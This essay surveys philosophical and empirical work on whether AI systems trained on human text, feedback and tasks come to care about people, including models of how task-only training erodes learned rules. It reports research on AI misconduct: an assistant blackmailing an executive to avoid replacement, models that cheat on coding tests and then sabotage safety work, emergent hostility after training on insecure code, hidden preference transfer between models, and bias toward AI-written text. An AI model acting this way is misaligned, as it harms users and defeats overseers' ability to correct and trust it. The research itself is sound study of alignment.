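Developers use a version of all four kinds of learning.

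| How a child learns | AI counterpart | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Imitating human text | Predicting what a person would write next |
| Inferring a goal | Working out preferences from choices | Explaining or predicting the choices |
| Being taught | Training on written principles | Answers that a judge thinks fit the principles |
| Approval and disapproval | Human feedback | Answers that people prefer |

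A language model first learns by predicting the next word of a text. If it gave the actual word a probability of *p*, its penalty is −log₂ *p*. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one in two and 3 bits for one in eight. This formula doesn't favour a nurse comforting a patient over a swindler emptying the patient's bank account, so the model has to learn how both characters behave.

Inferring preferences from choices works more like detective work. Suppose an agent sees a woman walk to work every day and wonders whether she wants exercise or wants to save the bus fare. It thinks the two are equally likely. On an ordinary day either goal would make her walk, so watching her tells it nothing. Then the city makes buses free for a day. Someone who wants exercise would still walk with a probability of 90%, and someone saving money would walk with a probability of only 10%. If she walks, the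 probability that she wants exercise becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90%.

Chai and Railton point out that behaviour usually fits many explanations, but that people have the same difficulty with one another and still make agreements and friends. A bigger difficulty here is that the agent ends up with a *belief* about the woman. A fitness coach could use that belief to help her, and an advertiser could use it to sell her shoes. The belief affects the agent's goals only if the designer also counts her getting what she wants as success for the agent.

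Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on written principles, has two stages. In the first, the model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against a principle, and rewrites it, and developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and those choices supply the reward. A principle can be entirely about people's welfare, but the model in training is rewarded for answers that look right to the model judging them.

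With human feedback, people compare two answers and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the AI to write answers with high scores. If the people comparing the answers can't tell a correct diagnosis from a reassuring one, both will get the same score.

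What a person approves of can also differ from what is good for them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton imagines a system that looks after an elderly man and notices a worrying change in one of his vital signs. The man doesn't want his doctor to know. A system that wanted only his approval would keep quiet, while one that cared about him would at least have to consider telling the doctor.

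None of these methods rewards caring directly, since training responds only to what a system does. But an agent might come to care if caring were a good way to produce the behaviour that training rewards.

### Moral learning as part of general intelligence

Railton gives the most detailed argument for expecting something like this. Many linguists used to think children must be born with a grammar, because their parents explain so little of it to them. Language models have since learned grammar from examples, using general learning methods. Railton suggests that children learn to notice what matters morally in a similar way, while they are only trying to predict what will happen next.

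To predict adults, an infant has to know more than how they treat her, so she also tracks who is competent and who is helpful to others, and uses this to decide whom to learn from. This gives her a picture of other people's interests that isn't centred on her own. She also has to trust people before she has proof that they deserve it, because the proof can only come from dealings that require trust. Railton thinks a machine could start with the same curiosity and the same willingness to trust and cooperate until someone gives it a reason to stop.

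He doesn't think children just absorb what adults tell them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes a substitute teacher who tells her pupils they must raise their hands before speaking. Three- and four-year-olds accept this rule. If she tells them to jab the child next to them with a pencil before speaking, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the other child. They get no reward for refusing and may get into trouble.

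Railton finds a similar kind of understanding in adults. He asks his students about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In one version, you can beckon to a large man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Between 60% and 70% of the students say you shouldn't. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a man standing beside it will follow the same signal, step onto the track and die. Between 70% and 90% say you should wave. Most would trust a roommate less for beckoning to the large man, but not for waving to the workers. Railton concludes that the students are judging what kind of person would do such a thing, using a model of human character that they have built up over years and can't easily put into words.

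If moral understanding and general intelligence develop from the same abilities, it might be hard to remove one without damaging the other. Railton cites research in which people with psychopathy had trouble paying attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. He accepts that manipulative people can be clever and successful, but they exploit communities that others have built, and he thinks they would be bad at building one that pools its knowledge. Self-driving cars that shared their data, for instance, would learn to drive safely sooner than cars that withheld it to gain an advantage.

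The evidence about psychopathy is weaker than the evidence about children. A single difference in the brain might cause both the lack of concern and the poor impulse control, in which case an AI could lack concern without having poor impulse control. An AI that learned to predict the students' answers would also know what makes a person seem trustworthy, which is useful to both honest and dishonest agents.

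On Railton's account, a machine could respond to ethical concerns if it could model what others want and gave their goals some weight for their own sake. He explains very well how an agent would come to model what others want, but says much less about why it would give their goals weight. Chai and Railton treat this as a separate requirement. They say that feedback from dealing with people could make AI agents safer only if the agents also had a reward function that counted harms and benefits to others.

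### Working out what a goal means

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen tries to derive caring from learning without adding that requirement. He starts with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its designers would have to tell it whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be too small to see or too flimsy to use, and whether it still counts if nobody is left to clip any paper. They couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

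Petersen argues that a machine could learn its final goal as people learn what they really want, like Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. People start with a vague aim and make it more specific by looking for an interpretation that fits with everything else they believe and want. One objection is that if the machine changes its final goal for a reason, whatever supplied the reason was its real final goal, and if it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's reply is that coherence can guide the choice of a goal without being a goal itself.

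Petersen then argues that coherence would lead the machine to take other people's goals into account. A coherent agent plans on behalf of its future self. But a program can copy itself, split in two or write a successor, so there is no sharp line between its future self and another agent that carries on its work. The same reasoning connects it to its designers, who made it much as it might make a successor. Their reasons for wanting paperclips therefore help determine what its goal is, and they presumably wanted paperclips that somebody could use. The designers got their own goals from other people, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this comes close to simply being ethical reasoning.

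The argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's successors back to its designers. The machine has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because otherwise it will get fewer paperclips. But adopting its designers' purposes wouldn't get it more paperclips, so it has no reason to adopt them unless it already cares about them. Similarly, a woman can understand that her parents had her so that someone would run the family shop, and still become a dentist. Petersen himself mentions that the philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to a similar argument by saying that a coherent Caligula could want as much suffering in the world as possible.

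A machine that was really unsure of its goal would also need some way to decide what to do. One proposal that Petersen discusses has it choose the plan with the best average result across the goals it might have, weighted by how likely each goal is. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that "paperclip" means something people can use and a 30% chance that it means anything of that shape. It could make a million paperclips for people to use, or ten billion by using the people as material too. If it averages the number of paperclips, the first plan is worth 1 million and the second is worth 0.3 × 10 billion = 3 billion. It would therefore choose the second plan and kill everyone, even though it believed its goal was probably to make paperclips that people can use.

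The machine could instead rate each plan from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the best possible result under each meaning. The first plan then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.0001, or about 0.7, and the second scores 0.3, so the machine picks the first and people survive. Someone has to choose between these ways of averaging before the machine has learned anything, and Petersen says it is a mystery how to specify the standard by which the machine would learn.

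He thinks his argument has about a 30% chance of being right. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to write out in full, because a machine with such a goal would have nothing to interpret. An example is making as many objects as possible of one exact shape and alloy.

### Minds that grow up in a culture

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the Oxford physicist David Deutsch argues that a machine with truly general intelligence would be a person, because it could create new explanations as people do. In his view, people, including children, learn from others by guessing what they mean and think, then criticizing and improving those guesses, rather than simply receiving ideas from a teacher. He argues that an artificial person would have to acquire its values the same way, and would then be a member of the culture it learned from. He thinks that trying to fix its goals through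 reward would either fail or prevent it from thinking creatively, and that it should have the same rights as anyone else in an open society.

Chai and Railton also compare making AI safe to raising children. They want an AI that can judge for itself rather than adopt whatever attitudes its users have, for the same reason that nobody wants a child to obey an abusive adult. They say its "upbringing" needs as much care as a human's.

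If Deutsch is right, an AI would start with the best ideas people have had about how to treat one another, but it would be free to reject them. Cultures also produce murderers, and Deutsch expects the contest between good and bad ideas to continue on any hardware. He relies on criticism to improve an artificial person's values over time, which is more plausible if values are a kind of idea than if they depend on drives that argument can't change.

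### Knowing what people value without valuing it

Dung replies to Railton in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He is willing to suppose that a superintelligent machine would be excellent at moral reasoning and would write better ethics papers than any philosopher. It might still want only paperclips, since the orthogonality thesis also covers skill at answering moral questions. The machine could think about whether its goal was worthwhile, but it would have no motive to change the goal, since that would mean fewer paperclips.

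Some philosophers think nobody can sincerely judge that an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Dung argues that this theory doesn't guarantee that a machine that knew all the moral truths would be moved by them, because the theory is about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, these philosophers would conclude that it hadn't really been making a moral judgment, but it would still have killed everyone.

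A test by Anthropic shows how an AI can use knowledge of what someone cares about against him. *AIs and Humans with Agency* (Mumford, 2026) describes the test. Researchers gave an AI office assistant access to emails that revealed an executive's affair, and the executive then told the assistant he was going to replace it. The assistant threatened to expose the affair. Mumford, a mathematician, gives this as an example of what goes wrong when AI systems lack deep social understanding, which people take about twenty years to develop. The assistant may well lack much of what an adult understands, but its threat depended on understanding that the executive wanted to keep his affair secret.

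People do change their final goals after thinking about them, which is a problem for Dung's argument. He suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic drives they don't revise, such as the drive to eat. He also suggests that AI may be different, because developers can train the same kind of system to pursue almost any reward, including a meaningless one. For example, programs trained to play video games have learned to go round in circles forever because that earned points.

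Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system that is good at a very wide range of real tasks. Nobody knows, and the answer could still help Railton's case. A system can score points in a boat race by going in circles, but perhaps no system could learn to run a hospital unless its reward had something to do with patients. Even then, the reward might be about the patients' test results rather than the patients themselves.

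### Whether someone would have to build the social drives

If a child cares about people partly because of how human brains work, an AI given the same lessons could learn something different. Chai and Railton acknowledge this difference, and Byrnes has a theory of what AI agents would be missing. According to the summary in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out knowing very little, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, revised in 2025, he locates the steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem and proposes that researchers work out how it produces social instincts.

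On this account, the girl learns from her grandfather's frown because her brain already makes it unpleasant. Schmidhuber's example of parents who punish a child for burning ants works in the same way. The child may come to see the ants as his parents do if he cares what they think, but if he cares only about the punishment, he learns to burn ants when nobody is looking. An AI would also need something inside it that made approval matter for the right reasons, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* Byrnes describes finding code that would produce this as an unsolved problem.

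One reply is that the drives may be simpler than the behaviour they lead to. Nobody is born with a sense of contract law, yet people become attached to rules that their societies took centuries to develop. Perhaps culture could produce such attachments from a few dispositions, such as the curiosity and default trust that Railton lists. But curiosity and trust are mainly ways to learn. An agent could be curious about people and trust them when they are reliable without caring what happens to them. The list probably also needs at least some concern for how others fare, which raises Byrnes's question about the code again.

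Another reply is that people don't need to know how a drive works to pass on its effects. People with social drives wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and they wrote about love, guilt and fairness because of those drives. Byrnes himself attributes the kindness of current chatbots largely to imitation. If imitation can copy concern for people along with the words, developers of language models have already avoided his unsolved problem, at least while imitation remains the main influence on the models' behavior.

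### Whether characters learned from text have goals

Some recent experiments suggest that an AI assistant's kindness is more than a style of writing, even though a language model can write as a pirate without wanting treasure.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without telling them. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as its views on humans and AI. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity. The original model almost never gave such answers. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a security class.

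So the model seems to have learned both how to write bad code and what sort of character would secretly give it to people, and to have taken on that character's other attitudes. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of activity inside such models that helped produce the hostile answers. In ordinary text, this pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters.

Training text can also give a model a better character. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. Adding many documents in which AI systems behaved well cut the share of misaligned choices on a test from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

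These results are evidence against the idea that a model learns only a way of speaking, because its attitudes changed together across subjects that its fine-tuning did not cover. They are weaker evidence about final goals, because the researchers mostly measured answers to questions. A character that expresses care for people may not keep acting for their benefit through weeks of work when doing so is inconvenient. The experiments also show that one character can easily replace another. A few thousand examples of bad code changed the attitudes of a model trained on a large part of what people have written, and it is hard to imagine the same examples doing that to an adult human.

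### Who the teachers are

Models can learn from other models or from programs, as well as from people and their writing. In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a model judges the answers. In the AI 2027 scenario, programs do almost all the grading for a fictional model called Agent-3. Developers routinely train new models on text that older models wrote.

A model can pass on preferences that its text never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists, which raised how often the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different originals. People checking the lists would have found only numbers, and a similar check might also miss a model passing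 on indifference to people.

If models trained other models over many generations, small losses of concern for people could add up. For illustration, if each generation kept 95% of its teacher's concern, about 36% (0.95²⁰) would be left after twenty generations. Human feedback could restore some of it each time, but only if the people giving it could see what had been lost.

Machine teachers could also have norms of their own. An agent that spends its time with other agents may learn to answer quickly, share data and keep agreements with them because they reward these things. Groups of AI agents can develop such conventions without anyone designing them. All the abilities Railton describes would still be useful to the agent. It would model what the others wanted, trust them until one cheated, and perhaps come to care how they fared. But it might not extend any of this to people, who would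 hardly have appeared in its training.

Children show a milder form of this. Railton notes that as infants learn more about social life, they begin to favour familiar people, and later people they see as part of their own group. He adds that working toward shared goals with outsiders can reduce the bias, and he wants machines to "grow up socially, as our partners in learning". To do this, developers would have to keep people involved in training even where another model could teach faster and more cheaply.

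## Whether learned regard for people survives later training on tasks

Suppose people teach an AI assistant never to send a confidential file to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Its developers then train it on thousands of office tasks, where a program gives it a point for every request it completes. Some requests come from people who aren't allowed to see the confidential files they ask for, and the assistant gets the point only if it sends them. The assistant may then unlearn the rule, even though nobody wanted it to.

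Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, use a mathematical model from evolutionary economics to work out how quickly this would happen. In the first stage, which they call socialization, people's rewards shape how the agent settles conflicts between its task and a rule of conduct. The second stage, task-only training, rewards the agent only for completing the task.

### Copies that succeed or fail together

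In the model, many copies of an agent meet the same situation at the same time, and each copy either completes the task or follows the rule. People then reward one of the two choices, the same one for every copy. Each copy that made that choice leaves the same number of copies in the next generation, and the others leave none. Developers do something similar when they run many copies of an AI model and carry only the successful ones into the next round of training.

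Suppose people reward the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, because it then succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, they all disappear the first time people reward the rule. The table shows what happens to different groups over ten generations if people reward the task eight times and the rule twice, and each successful copy leaves two copies.

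| Share of copies choosing the task | How often a copy succeeds | Size of the group after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Extinct |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 times its original size |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 times its original size |
| 50% | 50% | Unchanged |

The group that splits 80/20 grows fastest, although each of its copies succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Splitting lowers the group's success in most generations but ensures that some copies always survive.

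More generally, let *p* be how often people reward the task, *f* the share of copies that choose it, and *m* the number of copies that each successful copy leaves. The group's long-run growth rate is

log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* = *p*, so the best split matches how often people reward each choice. If they never reward sending the file, the best share is zero. The same formula therefore covers absolute rules and rules with exceptions.

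Growth regret is how much growth a group loses by splitting in some other way. It equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

For a 50/50 split in the example, this is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 using natural logarithms. The 50/50 group therefore shrinks by about 18% per generation relative to the 80/20 group, and after ten generations it is about a seventh as large, as in the table.

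Splitting helps only because the copies are all judged together. If each copy served a different customer and the customers judged independently, a group that always chose the task would grow fastest. If the copies were judged together in half the generations and separately in the rest, the best share choosing the task would be about 88%. So the 80/20 result applies best where one company or regulator sets the standard for every copy.

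### Three ways to settle a conflict

An agent that always completes its task scores very well in task-only training, but in the 80/20 example a group of such agents would last only five generations on average. A high training score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave well among people.

A designer could instead give the agent fixed weights for the value of the task and the seriousness of breaking the rule. Brennan and colleagues tested this on 144 invented situations, in which both quantities range from 0.25 to 3. People never reward the task in the 60 situations where the seriousness is 2 or more. In the others, they reward it more often the more its value exceeds the seriousness of the breach. With the best possible weights, the chance that the agent chooses the task is

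1 / (1 + e^−(2.18 × value − 2.98 × seriousness)).

Suppose sending a certain file has a seriousness of 2.5. If the task has a value of 1, the agent sends the file about 0.5% of the time. That rises to 29% at a value of 3 and 97% at a value of 5, so someone could get the file by making the request sound urgent enough. The designer could prevent this by giving the task's value no weight, but the agent would then complete the task at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it to.

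The third option is an agent that learns from experience by counting. If it starts with one count for each choice, and people have rewarded the task *k* times in *n* encounters with a situation, it chooses the task with probability

(1 + *k*) / (2 + *n*).

The value of the task doesn't appear in this formula, so nobody can sway the agent by raising it. The agent began to do better than the best fixed weights after about nine lessons in each situation. After about 139, its growth regret was 0.005, compared with 0.074 for those weights.

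Even after all those lessons, the counting agent broke the rule more often than the agent with fixed weights did in 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task. In a new situation, it chooses the task half the time. It could use counts from similar situations, but it would have to recognize that they were similar, and the model includes no way for it to learn this.

### How task-only training undoes the lessons

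Suppose the counting agent has had 100 lessons about a confidential file, and people rewarded it for keeping the file private every time. Its developers then put it through task-only training, where the same request comes up *n* more times and sending the file earns the reward each time. The chance that it sends the file is now

(1 + *n*) / (102 + *n*).

| Task-only exposures | Chance of sending the file |
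|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 25 | 20% |
| 50 | 34% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 75% |

After 100 lessons, it takes 100 exposures to make the agent as likely to send the file as to withhold it. This agrees with Brennan and colleagues' general proof that, for an agent that starts with equal counts, the number of exposures needed equals the number of lessons.

But people will probably see the agent break the rule long before that. If they check one copy at each exposure, they will more likely than not have caught a violation after 12 exposures. With 1,000 lessons instead of 100, reversal takes ten times as long, but the typical wait for a first violation rises only to 37 exposures. The wait grows with the square root of the number of lessons, because each exposure makes the next violation a little more likely and these small chances add up.

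Running many copies shortens the wait further. If 100 copies get the request at once, the chance that at least one sends the file on the first exposure is 1 − (101/102)^100, or about 63%, before task-only training has had any effect. The lessons have made each copy 99% reliable, which isn't enough for a company that runs thousands of copies and can't tolerate a single leak.

Task training can also come first. An agent that starts with 100 task-only exposures sends the file 99% of the time, and it then needs 100 lessons to bring this down to half. Developers who leave training on conduct until last may therefore have to undo much of what the agent learned from tasks.

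### Agents that forget

The counting agent gives old lessons as much weight as new ones. Suppose another agent gives more weight to recent experience, and after each exposure moves its probability a tenth of the way toward the choice that was just rewarded. If people's lessons have brought its chance of sending the file to zero, then after *n* task-only exposures the chance is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, no matter how many lessons people gave it. That is 41% after five exposures and 52% after seven.

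If people change their minds about a rule, an agent that forgets old lessons will adapt sooner than one that weighs every lesson equally. But the agent that forgets will behave well only as long as people keep rewarding good behavior. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep people involved after an agent is in use, in addition to any benefit for what the agent comes to care about.

### Rules that experience can't change

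Developers might avoid the problem by making some actions impossible. In the model, an absolute ban is equivalent to starting the agent with infinitely many counts for the rule, which no experience could outweigh.

A large finite number of counts gives most of the same protection for a while. An agent that starts with one count for each choice breaks the rule an average of 4.5 times over 139 encounters with a situation where people never reward the task. A second agent that instead starts with 10,000 counts for the rule breaks it an average of 0.014 times. After 100 further lessons from people, about 10,100 task-only exposures would make this second agent as likely to break the rule as to keep it.

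An agent could also start out 99% sure that people *never* reward breaking the rule. This belief protects the agent well among people, but hardly at all in task-only training, where the first reward for breaking the rule proves the belief wrong. The agent is then as easy to retrain as one that never held the belief.

A ban does harm if its designers are mistaken. A ban on sharing medical records, for example, would stop an assistant from sending them to an ambulance crew. If people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a group with an absolute ban dies out after 20 encounters on average. A group of 100 copies that starts with one count for each choice has a 92% chance of surviving 139 encounters, while a group that starts with 10,000 counts for the rule has a 0.1% chance of doing so. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend bans only where designers can be sure of the rule, and learning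 elsewhere.

These extinctions follow partly from the assumption that a copy that makes the wrong choice leaves no copies of itself. Suppose instead that a copy that refuses a rewarded task still leaves half as many copies as a successful one. The best policy is then always to follow the rule unless people reward the task more than half the time. After 100 lessons, an agent that acted on its estimate in this way wouldn't break the rule at all in its first 100 task-only exposures. Developers may therefore be able to protect good conduct by penalizing refusals less in later training, without forbidding anything absolutely.

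### Tests on small neural networks

Because real AI agents don't keep separate counts for each situation, Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, on the same 144 situations. Each network went through 20,000 generations of human rewards (about 139 per situation), then 3,000 generations of task-only training (about 21 per situation).

Some of the networks learned to predict which choice would earn the reward. Others learned to repeat whatever had earned a reward, which is closer to how developers train AI agents on tasks. Within each group, some networks trained only on the newest example, while others kept training on examples from their whole history, a technique called replay. The table shows how often the networks broke the absolute rules at the end.

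| Learner | Violations after task-only training |
|---|---|
| Counting agent | 13% |
| Predicts rewards, with replay | 12% |
| Predicts rewards, without replay | Over 99% |
| Repeats rewarded choices, with replay | Almost none |
| Repeats rewarded choices, without replay | 100% |

Without replay, the networks that predicted rewards lost their good conduct within four exposures per situation. With replay, one of these networks behaved much like the counting agent. After Brennan and colleagues gave it 14, 139 or 1,389 lessons per situation, reversing those lessons took 15, 129 and 1,197 exposures respectively. The version without replay took one exposure each time.

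The network that repeated rewarded choices was best at keeping to the rule when it had replay, probably because its record still contained far more rewards for following the rule than for breaking it. If so, it would abruptly start breaking the rule once those rewards were outnumbered. Replay also preserves rule-breaking learned earlier. When task-only training came first, the reward-predicting network with replay still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations among people. Without replay, it got below that level in about 30 generations.

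The networks did worse when the stakes were higher than in training. When a task was twice as valuable as any in training, the networks that predicted rewards broke an absolute rule 8% or 9% of the time on average, while those that repeated rewarded choices broke one 69% of the time with replay and 83% without. Brennan and colleagues also gave one reward-predicting network an extra input that marked the situations with absolute rules. This raised its violation rate in the same test to 43%. The results varied a lot between the five runs, but they suggest that clearly labelling a rule doesn't ensure a network will apply it in new cases.

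### Keeping a rule and caring about people

Brennan and colleagues' model describes an agent's conduct, not its final goals. The agent's objectives stay the same, and experience changes only how often it puts one ahead of the other. An assistant that keeps a file private because it cares about the patient would have the same counts as one that does so for the reward.

The agents in the model don't have to learn. Each agent in a population could instead have a fixed habit, such as sending the file 30% of the time, with agents copied more often if their habits fit the rewards. Brennan and colleagues show that, if the habits are suitably spread at the start, the population's average behaviour follows exactly the same formula as the counting agent's. People could therefore see a population become more considerate even though no agent in it had changed.

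The same arithmetic applies if people reward bad conduct. If a company rewarded its assistant for hiding fees from customers, a hundred of those lessons would last as long as a hundred lessons in honesty. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their agents can't deceive the people who judge them or stop to ask for advice. A real assistant could ask whether the person requesting a file has permission to see it, which would often remove the conflict.

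An experiment with simple agents in mazes comes closer to testing goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes. Most learned to reach one target, such as a black diamond, and then a different one, such as a red cross. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, some of which it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object could predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

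After learning to pursue the second target, the agents still valued features of the first, even features that appeared nowhere in the later training. When the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second target. An agent's final values could therefore depend on the order of its training.

This is more encouraging than the example of the confidential file, but the second stage of training was different. The new mazes contained only the new target, so an agent lost nothing by still valuing the old one. In the file example, the agent loses a point each time it follows the rule. An agent that cares about people might keep doing so through months of mathematics problems that don't involve people, but not through training that rewards it for misleading them. The counting agent behaves the same way, since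 its counts for a situation change only when that situation comes up. Large language models may not keep what they learn in different situations so separate.

### What later training does to language models

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes an experiment that closely matches task-only training. Researchers trained language models on harmless tasks, such as navigating websites, and then asked them to do harmful ones. The training made the models better at their work, but also more likely to carry out harmful requests. The harmful tasks they newly completed included illegal file sharing and writing code that attackers could exploit. The models may have learned to start working on whatever they were asked to do, since the training made the opening words of a compliant answer much more likely. The results are evidence that the models lost the habit of refusing,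 but not necessarily that they cared less about people.

Training that rewards cheating can lead models to misbehave in other ways. In a 2025 experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information on how to cheat on coding tests, then used rewards to train them on tests where cheating worked. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. The counting agent would have learned only to cheat on the tests.

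MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this effect with a method similar to inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave without the instruction. One plausible reason this works is that cheating is much weaker evidence of a dishonest character when the model has permission to cheat. This would also explain why Betley and colleagues' model didn't become hostile when it was trained on flawed code that users had asked for. The method requires developers to know in advance what kind of cheating their tests allow.

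Training a model to behave well in some situations can also improve its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for honesty, caution, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. This training made up only 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The model did better than one trained on the standard mixture alone on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to people. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten tests they checked. So the improvement depended more on what they rewarded than on the subjects of the conversations.

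They then tried to undo the effect by training the model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how much its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with those of a model that hadn't yet had this reinforcement learning.

| Test | Fall without the earlier training | Fall with it |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
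| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the one with the earlier training changed much less in other ways. This doesn't show that the training in good conduct was the cause. The comparison model had received none of the reinforcement learning, including the ordinary 95%, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say that a large amount of any such training might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

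Bad training can be just as hard to undo. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that training a small model on harmful examples from a narrow field made it misbehave in unrelated tasks, even when only 10% of the training data was harmful. Later training on harmless examples reduced the misbehaviour considerably but didn't remove it.

### Early lessons and later training

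For the counting agent, a lesson has the same effect whenever it comes, and for an agent that forgets, the latest lessons matter most. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that for some purposes the earliest lessons matter most. They added short comments to about 10% of the documents used to first train language models to predict text. In each comment, a fictional assistant judged the text it had just read against a written set of values. The same comments appeared from the start of this first stage for some models and only near the end for others.

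The models that saw the comments from the beginning made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. Their advantage over models that saw the comments late grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one with more training. Models that saw the comments late were at least as good at resisting users who tried to trick them into helping with something harmful. The comments helped less when a model's later training as an assistant didn't match the fictional assistant's character. The models were small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters. Choosing well in a written dilemma is also easier than giving up a reward to help someone.

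Teaching a model the reasons for good conduct may also help. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that documents explaining why an action was right improved a model's behaviour in new tests more than examples of good behaviour alone. Some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

For AI agents, the most important case is long reinforcement learning aimed at making them more capable. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists two open questions about such training: whether a model's good conduct would survive it, and whether mixing in earlier lessons (replay) would change the result. Brennan and colleagues have proposed an experiment that could help answer them. Researchers would train a language model on tasks that sometimes conflict with a rule, first with people judging its choices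 and then with a program that rewards only completion. They would vary the length of each stage, run the experiment with and without replay, and count the task-only exposures before the model first broke the rule.

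## How current models treat humans compared with other machines

Today's AI models have already learned from human writing, human feedback and long training on tasks, so how they treat people and other machines is some evidence of what this training produces. Researchers have had models choose between advertisements, divide points, decide whose answers to believe, and evaluate colleagues who might be shut down or fired.

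### Whose descriptions models choose

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models discriminate against people by keeping a product the same and changing whether a person or a language model described it. They adapted the method from a study published in 2007, in which economists sent Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names.

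The study used 109 products from an online marketplace, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. Five language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, then wrote their own descriptions. For the products, they worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement, so both descriptions relied on the same facts. The models then had to recommend one item from each pair, and the prompts didn't mention who had written either description. Human research assistants faced similar choices, also without knowing who wrote the descriptions. The table shows how often the models and the humans chose the item with the AI description.

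| Items | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

If two shops sold the same kettle and only one had GPT-4 write its advertisement, AI assistants like these would recommend that shop to about 89 of every 100 customers, compared with 36 for the human judges.

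Models might choose AI-written descriptions because they are better. Laurito and colleagues assume that if a writing style were real evidence of an item's quality, people would respond to it too, so they count as bias only how much more often models choose the AI text than people do. By this measure, the bias is large for products, smaller for papers, and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

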